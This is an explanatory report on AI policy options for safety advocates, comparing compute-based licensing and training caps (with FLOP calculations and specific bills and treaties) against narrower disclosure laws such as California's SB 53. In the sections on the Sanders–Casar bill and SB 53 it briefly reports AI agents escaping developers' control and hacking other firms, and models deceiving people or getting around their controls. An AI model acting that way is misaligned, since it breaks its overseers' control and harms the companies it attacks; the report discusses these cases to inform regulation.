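# Choosing policy goals in AI safety advocacy: licences and limits for large training runs, or narrower rules

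## The choice advocates face

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that people could use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could lose control of AI systems altogether. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. One way they fear it could arise is through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

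An advocacy group has to decide what to ask for because it typically has little money and few meetings with legislators. Meetings are scarce partly because companies want them too. In 2023, the AI industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society had, according to the essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. A group that uses its meetings on one request has fewer left for another, and the first request may affect its reputation with officials when it makes the second.

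One option is to regulate computing power, or compute, which means both the total computation a task uses and the hardware that supplies it. Licensing would forbid developers from starting a large training run, the process that produces an AI model, until a public authority had approved it. A training cap would set a legal limit on the size of any training run, whoever carries it out. Either rule needs a way to find undeclared runs, so proposals often add chip tracking, for instance through location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual version that starts with a duty to notify the government of large runs, then adds risk assessment and later prior approval. This option is attractive because the state could stop a dangerous model before it is trained.

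The other option is narrower measures that leave the decision to train a model with the company. A transparency law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models as each law defines them, to publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not let the state stop a model. Advocates often add independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The case for these measures rests largely on timing. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) favours an international ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, but grants that light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. In the United States, a federal law of this kind can include a preemption clause, which overrides state laws on the same subject and can replace a stronger state law with a weaker national one.

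Many proposals lie between the two. *Radical Optionality*, for example, recommends reporting duties, information-gathering powers and whistleblower protection to build governments' capacity to regulate without creating large barriers to innovation. Other positions are weaker than either option. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a camp in that community that tends to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments over binding standards.

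### How to measure a training run

Current AI models contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, specialised processors, known as GPUs or AI chips, run data through the model, measure the error in its output and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Training a large model takes many of these chips working together for weeks or months. Developers also use them to run the model once it is trained.

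The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give two ways to work out the total. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

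training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual number format.

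At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 23 days. The run on 10,000 chips would take about 580 days at 20% utilisation and about 190 days at 60%. Developers of leading models usually train for two to four months, so in practice a run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 20,000 to 40,000 H100s.

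The other method starts from the model's design. Predicting each token of training text (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 67 days to reach the lower figure.

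A developer can apply the second method before training begins, but checking the result requires details of the model and its data that companies keep confidential. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators, partly because it exposes less of this information. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. PPC Land reports that the European Commission's guidelines accept either method within a 30% margin of error.

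These totals matter in law because of compute thresholds, which are numbers of FLOP or FLOP/s above which a legal duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. The duty may be to get a licence or to file a report, so either of the advocates' two options can use a compute threshold.

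The largest runs have already passed both numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer figure from the New York Times of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

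### Why advocates settled on compute

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people to build an AI model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control, and much of the later work builds on their argument.

Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a building that needs permits, cooling and a power supply. Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one person's work is not available for another's. Published data and algorithms are not excludable. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed,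 but there is no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Regulators can use these properties more easily because very few firms make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
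| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is easy to control, but that alone does not make it the right target. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it is training, and that small specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, restate the advantages of controlling compute but add that controls on chips are among the bluntest tools available, since a shortage of chips holds back medical research as much as weapons development. Such controls also encourage buyers to find other suppliers and researchers to find methods that need less compute.

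The claim that a compute rule would affect only a handful of companies also needs some care. Belfield expects regulators to deal with five to ten firms, which is plausible for the very largest runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each as fast as one H100 chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab in between. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a rule could apply to the developer, the chips' owner or both.

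But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at that date, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Those shares imply a world supply of more than 11 million H100-equivalents. The 10,000 chips in the worked example are less than a thousandth of that and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. If a threshold stays fixed while the supply of chips grows, more organisations will be able to cross it.

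### Models, uses and companies

A law must also specify what it applies to, which is separate from how strict it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish three approaches in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Model-based rules cover any model with a certain property, usually training compute above a threshold. Use-based rules cover particular applications, such as decisions about loans or jobs, and often bind the organisation that uses the system. Entity-based rules cover companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and can extend to all of a company's risky activities.

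The argument for regulating models is that rules on use may come too late. Sastry and colleagues note that a copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves can steal it. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it. Belfield adds that people often discover what a model can do only after training, so a law that applies earlier has to rely on a proxy such as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that compute will remain a useful proxy. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that works through a problem before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

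*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for use-based rules. It says regulators should generally choose their targets by what a system does and its consequences, because technical boundaries go out of date. Such rules can forbid one application and leave the rest alone, but they also reach far more people than rules on training do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill on automated decisions under which an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment. Users can also do little about a model that has learned to deceive them, since the fault arose in training.

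Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. The leading firms change more slowly than their models do, and a company-wide rule can address stolen algorithms or sabotage by staff, which can't be detected from a model's properties. Regulators also wouldn't have to define when an updated model counts as a new one. They acknowledge, however, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers too small for the rule to cover.

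Any of these approaches can be mild or severe. The options Ball and Ramakrishnan give for companies range from disclosure to operating licences and continuous inspections like those in the nuclear industry. A training cap is the exception, because it limits individual runs and so must be defined by their size.

For an advocacy group, a more practical difference is how easily anyone can check compliance. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a regulator can easily confirm that a company has submitted a model for review, but not that its internal practices match its public commitments. Checking those practices takes audits, investigations or whistleblowers, and without them a transparency law may do little more than require companies to publish documents. Curl and Rozenshtein also cite research which found that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. If so, advocates may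 do better to ask for money for inspectors than for larger fines.

### Evidence that bears on the choice

Technical studies that compare training compute with what models can do can show whether a compute threshold picks out the dangerous models and how quickly smaller runs catch up. They have no bearing on whether a legislature would adopt a threshold. Engineering studies of chip tracking deal with enforcement. A prototype that works in a laboratory is good evidence that a rule is technically possible, but weaker evidence that it would work against a chip owner with the money and motive to evade it.

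How much advocates should ask for is partly a question about bargaining. A large demand might make a smaller one look moderate, or it might lead policymakers to dismiss the group making it. Researchers can use formal models to work out when each would happen, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Experiments can test part of this by showing different demands to randomly chosen groups and comparing their opinions afterwards. Surveys measure how much support each policy has. The respondents in both experiments and surveys are usually members of the public, who give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal and do not have to vote on it in a legislature.

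Past campaigns offer advocates the most relevant evidence, because they involve real legislators under pressure from lobbyists. However, there are few cases, and groups choose their demands partly by what they think will pass. Even if narrow bills pass more often, that alone would not show that a group achieves more by asking for narrower rules.

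## What licences and limits on training runs would require

Several advocacy groups and two members of the US Congress have proposed controls on training runs in enough detail to compare them. Some proposals rely on licensing alone, others add a training cap, and the congressional bill would also ban superintelligence itself. The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so groups that ask for "limits on compute" may want very different laws.

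### The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the fullest licensing draft in April 2024, a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Legislators can adopt a model bill or borrow from it. The group offered to develop the bill further with other interested parties in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the bill's core ideas but not all its details, went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

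The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. The agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start out as low concern, with no duties for its developer. From 10^24 FLOP it would be medium concern, and the developer would have to register it and test it monthly. Permits would depend on what the model can do rather than on compute. A model would need them if it became high concern, either because it had a capability that could pose major security risks or because it was close to the frontier of AI development.

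A run of 10^24 FLOP is small by current standards. A cluster of 100 H100s at 50% utilisation would finish one in about 230 days, and Meta used about 38 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should be higher.

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose chatbot with a budget of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before training starts, it registers who is doing the work, where, for what purpose and with how much compute at most. It then tests the model every month. If the model scores 80% or more on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the company must stop training and report the result, because the model is now high concern. To go on, it needs four permits:

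- **Hardware.** This permit covers one particular collection of chips. Reviewers look at how the company checks its customers' identities and how it protects the site against hackers and thieves. If the company later expands the cluster substantially, it has to apply again.
- **Training.** The company states the most capable model it intends to build and why that would be safe. It must also offer a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop, and a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, which may mean a complete halt. Reviewers also consider safeguards against the model escaping during training.
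- **Model weights.** Weights are the parameters of a trained model. The company has to show that it can prevent theft and restrict access to others with a permit.
- **Deployment.** This permit covers one version of the model and a particular set of users. The company needs evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. Reviewers consider whether it could help to make biological weapons, speed up AI research or copy itself without human help.

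Three randomly selected officials, with help from private technical evaluators, would decide each application within 60 days. They could approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as an outside audit, a compute limit or mandatory insurance. If a company applied for its permits one at a time and each panel took the full 60 days, the reviews would add eight months. A company that was refused a permit could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected that only the applicant gets several attempts, even though the worst error would be to approve a dangerous model.

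Some of the bill's wording would cause trouble in ordinary business. A developer would need a new training permit to add a "feature" that it left out of its application, but the bill does not clearly define the term. On one reading that Mowshowitz discusses, adding a button to the user interface would require a new permit and making the model more efficient would not, even though efficiency matters more for safety.

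The draft treats specialised systems more lightly. Uses such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Existing systems would keep their legal status. Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download would find approval harder to get. Under the bill, reviewers must consider the benefits of open development and may not refuse these developers automatically. But the deployment criteria include tracing users, preventing modifications and being able to shut the model down, and these developers can do none of this. Mowshowitz concluded that an open model of high concern could not reasonably pass. Green-Lowe, writing as the Center's executive director, defended the bill in a letter to the editor of *reason* magazine, pointing out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would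 have to treat them fairly. But a fee waiver doesn't help an applicant who fails most of the criteria.

The top level, extremely high concern, comes close to a ban. The agency would have 12 months to define this level and 30 months to write the deployment requirements. It would have to consider whether a developer has mathematical proof that the system is aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz believes no system powerful enough for this level could currently meet these conditions.

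Anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Someone who used or improved a frontier model without ever applying would commit a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of one year. Mowshowitz noted that this gives a developer who expects a refusal a reason not to apply. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, so victims could claim damages without proving negligence. In an emergency the president could suspend permits, seize weights or order a general moratorium for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. According to Green-Lowe, the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

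A year later, the Center published a milder version that exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Private auditors would certify a model's safeguards before the agency decided whether to grant a deployment permit, and the government would compensate innocent parties after an emergency intervention. The Center also told congressional offices in *Model Legislation* (2025) that they were welcome to use parts of the text without adopting all of it.

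The new exemption is a very large concession. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation, roughly 900 times the 2024 threshold. A training budget also covers failed experiments and smaller models, so a company could reach the $1 billion limit when its largest run had used far less compute than that. Even so, the redraft would exempt most of the developers that the original would have required to run monthly tests.

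### Proposals that add a cap

Under the Center's bill, a company with good enough evidence could eventually train a model of almost any size. Other groups do not believe anyone can yet produce such evidence for the most powerful models, and would forbid training them altogether. *Taking Control* by Miotti and Wasil (2023), an early example, proposes a worldwide cap on training compute. Below the cap, developers of powerful systems would first have to show that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. A multinational consortium would do its own research on advanced AI and be able to halt development in a crisis.

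Four proposals from 2025 are more specific. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years through national licensing laws and then an international system. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes keeping AI as a tool and not building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, focuses on chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues).

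*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in these and four other papers into 34 types. The Institute's treaty includes 26 of them, and the other three proposals include eight to ten each. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre both rely on licences, official approval before training, a registry of chip locations and a way to switch chips off remotely. Aguirre adds cryptographic proof that a developer carried out the run it declared. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit chip production, control exports and build licence checks into the chips' own software. The treaty would require its parties to move their AI chips into facilities where inspectors would monitor what the chips are doing. Operators would have to turn off chips if inspectors could not be sure what they were doing. The treaty would also require monitoring of where AI researchers work.

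Koopmanschap and Barten also collected the thresholds in the four cap proposals. The table adds the Center's 2024 bill for comparison.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring: total FLOP | Licence or monitoring: speed | Prohibition: total FLOP | Prohibition: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | 10^24, registration and tests | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s |
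| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | None | 10^25 | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^22, monitoring | 16 H100s | 10^24 | None |

Limits on computing speed mean that a cluster would take a long time to exceed the limit on total training compute. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s allows about 10,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster running at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 230 days. Under the treaty, which works on a much smaller scale, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach the cap.

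The treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a developer could start with a model from before the agreement and keep improving it in small steps, each below the cap.

### Why the caps differ by a factor of 1,000

The caps of 10^27 FLOP would allow current models but stop the largest from growing. When Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* proposed them, every known model was below that level. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would still be legal, and GPT-6 Astra would be only just legal. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, the next generation would be illegal.

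The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the compute used to train existing models. Under it, a company could not legally repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The treaty sets the cap low to leave a wide margin of safety, partly because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. At the same threshold, the Center's bill would start monthly tests rather than ban the run.

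The three proposals that set both a supervision threshold and a cap all put the cap at 100 times the level where supervision starts. They place that range at different levels, so they differ on whether the models that companies sell today are acceptable. Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap of 10^25 FLOP would also rule out new models the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a compute cap must fall as algorithms improve if it is to keep covering the same capabilities. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, for example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 FLOP, where licensing currently starts in two of the proposals, in a little over four years. It would reach the treaty's 10^24 FLOP about two years later.

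*A Narrow Path* would let regulators lower its thresholds, and the treaty would have a technical body revise its own. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which would slow the problem down but extend the law from large data centres to individual scientists' work. Aguirre's cap and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues are also fixed amounts of compute, so they would need the same downward revision. The Center's bill provides for a yearly review of the thresholds for high concern, but Mowshowitz noted that the agency would only have to consider whether they were strict enough. He would have it also consider whether they were still necessary.

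Lower caps are also harder to enforce, because developers can break them with fewer chips in smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden data centres become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A falling cap therefore requires tracking methods that improve as the cap falls.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system to follow the pause. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they base their case partly on promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause or stop development if their models outgrew their safeguards. The sponsors argue that none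 of the three has done so, even after AI agents escaped the companies' control and hacked into other firms' systems.

The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could have covered models already on sale. In their September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

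The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already seen language models deceive people in tests, so a strict reading of the deception criterion could ban much of what the industry sells. A regulator would probably have to set a minimum degree of deception, which is hard to measure.

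Bans on capabilities are hard to apply before training, for the reason Belfield gives. The bill's temporary pause avoids this problem by using a compute threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about 23 days.

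During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release any not already released. If the rule on modification has no exceptions, it would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress provided money and officials wrote regulations. A president or Congress could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

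Licensing would then begin. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need final approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved.

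The bill was still in committee in December 2026, and Sanders plans to revive it in the new Congress in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Official discretion and prior restraint

Critics of licensing often object first to the power it gives officials. The Center's 2024 bill would have reviewers score an applicant's reputation, among other things, so a company could follow every rule and still not get a permit. Mowshowitz, who wants a licensing law, found this uncomfortable and warned that an administration could use it against people it disliked.

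Other clauses would have made the agency harder to overrule. The agency could have reissued a rule Congress had rejected after changing one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If a new rule made a definition stricter, a court could have weakened it only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read. Mowshowitz agreed that the 20% clause should go, but argued that companies will find ways around any fixed list of requirements and that Congress is too slow to keep updating one.

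This objection also has a constitutional version. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the bill as prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, which US courts rarely allow. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges to AI restrictions under administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment, which protects speech. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators draft it carefully.

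The law is unsettled on how far training or releasing a model counts as speech. Courts have generally expected licensing schemes that affect speech to have definite standards and quick judicial review. The Center's bill includes a deadline and court review, but its open-ended scoring would be hard to defend. A training cap gives officials much less discretion because they only have to determine whether a run exceeds a set number.

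Supporters of a statute can also point out that the US government already uses this kind of discretion without one. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models, yet Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the administration's voluntary framework as licensing in all but name and saw the government's use of export controls on Anthropic as an implied threat to other developers. Both groups want Congress to act, so they have an interest in describing the present system this way. If they are right, companies would be better off under a law with published criteria and a right of appeal. But the same events suggest that an administration might use a formal licensing power to punish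 a company that refused to cooperate.

### Incumbents and concentrated power

Large companies can pay for lawyers and insurance, and withstand months of delay, more easily than new ones can. Scoring a company's reputation and proven abilities would favour large companies further. The Center's answer was to exempt smaller developers, through fee waivers and fast-track forms in 2024 and through the $1 billion threshold in 2025. This protects most start-ups, but not a new company that tries to compete with the leaders, since it would need the same permits without their track record.

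If a cap bars everyone from exceeding 10^27 FLOP, the leading companies can no longer stay ahead by training larger models, and others can catch up in model size. A pause favours incumbents more. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies could keep selling large models they had already released, but a competitor with an unreleased model of the same size could not release it.

A related worry is that control over AI would pass to a single agency, a president or an international body. The emergency powers in the Center's bill, for example, would let a president seize a company's model weights. Mowshowitz replied that some official has to be able to stop an AI system that is about to cause a catastrophe, and that it is better to set out that power and its time limit in law than to have a president improvise. Sanders argues that power is already too concentrated in a few technology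 companies.

These replies are weaker for a plan like Miotti and Wasil's, in which an international consortium would do its own research on advanced AI. If only the consortium could exceed the cap, it would have the most powerful systems in the world, and everyone else would depend on its members to use them well. A cap without exceptions would avoid this, but the world would lose any discoveries the consortium might have made.

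### Lost benefits

Larger models might speed up medicine and science, and a law that delays those models would delay those gains. Sponsors usually reply that they are restricting only a small part of AI. In Roll Call, Casar says that he hopes for medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The Center's bill similarly has a fast track for specialised tools.

The strength of this argument depends on the threshold. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, researchers would keep today's general-purpose models and lose only the improvement that larger ones might bring. The treaty's cap would prevent companies from training replacements for models that people already use. A threshold based on total FLOP also applies regardless of a model's purpose, so a very large model for designing medicines would need an exemption, which would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use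 it for general-purpose models.

Supporters of a ban mostly accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is far worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely will weigh the same delay to medical research differently, and drafting the law better would not settle that disagreement.

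### Rivals abroad

A national law does not bind developers in other countries. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI, told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reports that critics, some of them in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry sets its own limits on risk, which is an argument against voluntary commitments but does not address foreign competition.

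The bill does more to meet the objection, because it would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence and would make export controls part of that policy. But the pause would start before any agreement existed. If American training runs stopped growing, a foreign developer whose largest runs were a fifth the size and growing fivefold a year would catch up in one year. A short pause might therefore do the United States little harm, but a pause of several years would depend on other governments joining or on export controls that kept chips from them.

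Some advocates would rather negotiate first. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

The proposals for international caps are meant to solve this problem by covering every major power. The treaty would restrict access to chips and cloud computing for countries that stayed out, and those countries would have few other suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips use. This gives the parties to an agreement considerable power over outsiders while the supply chain stays this concentrated. They would have less power over a party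 that already owns millions of chips and decides to cheat.

### Unused chips under a cap

A training cap does not by itself stop companies from buying chips. They could keep building data centres to run existing models, and could later use those chips for training. If the cap then ended, or someone broke it, the next model might be far larger than any before it, with no intermediate models for people to study. Researchers call this a compute overhang.

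Training runs could become much larger as soon as a cap ended. If OpenAI put all its computing power, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, into one run at 50% utilisation, it could reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP in about 13 days and ten times the cap in about four and a half months. If a cap lasted three years while the largest possible run kept growing fivefold a year, the first run afterwards could be 125 times the legal limit.

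A cap would also reduce demand for chips, since companies could no longer use them for ever larger training runs. The size of the reduction is uncertain because customers would still want chips to run the models they have. Al Ramiah and colleagues and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would also limit chip production directly. Koopmanschap and Barten list no production limit for *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's proposal. The speed caps in those two proposals would keep chips from working together in one enormous cluster but would not eliminate the chips.

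A regulator could also raise a cap in small steps and test the new models at each one. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described something similar, with limits on AI capability that rise as safety techniques improve. Small steps would prevent a sudden jump when a cap ends by agreement, but not if a government left a treaty without warning and used its existing data centres for training. The size of the jump would then depend on how many chips that government had been allowed to accumulate.

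## What the narrower laws and bills require

Legislators have so far passed much milder rules than licences or caps. California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The European Union also makes them test their models and reduce the risks they find. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add licensed inspectors and let the government suspend a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive has gone further and proposed letting the government block training.

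### Disclosure in three states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first, in September of that year. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

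Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. They must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do in response. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights, the use of outside testers, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

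The company decides most of what goes into the framework. It has to describe its approach to each subject, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard and no test that a model must pass. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the model had deceived the developer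 to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The public will see little of these reports. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public records request, and the state may redact trade secrets from the copies it shares with legislators and the governor. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary that does not identify companies.

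SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on what the company has done. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

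Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to publish and report, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same basic design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

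New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost. This resembles a licence, but developers do not have to show that their models are safe.

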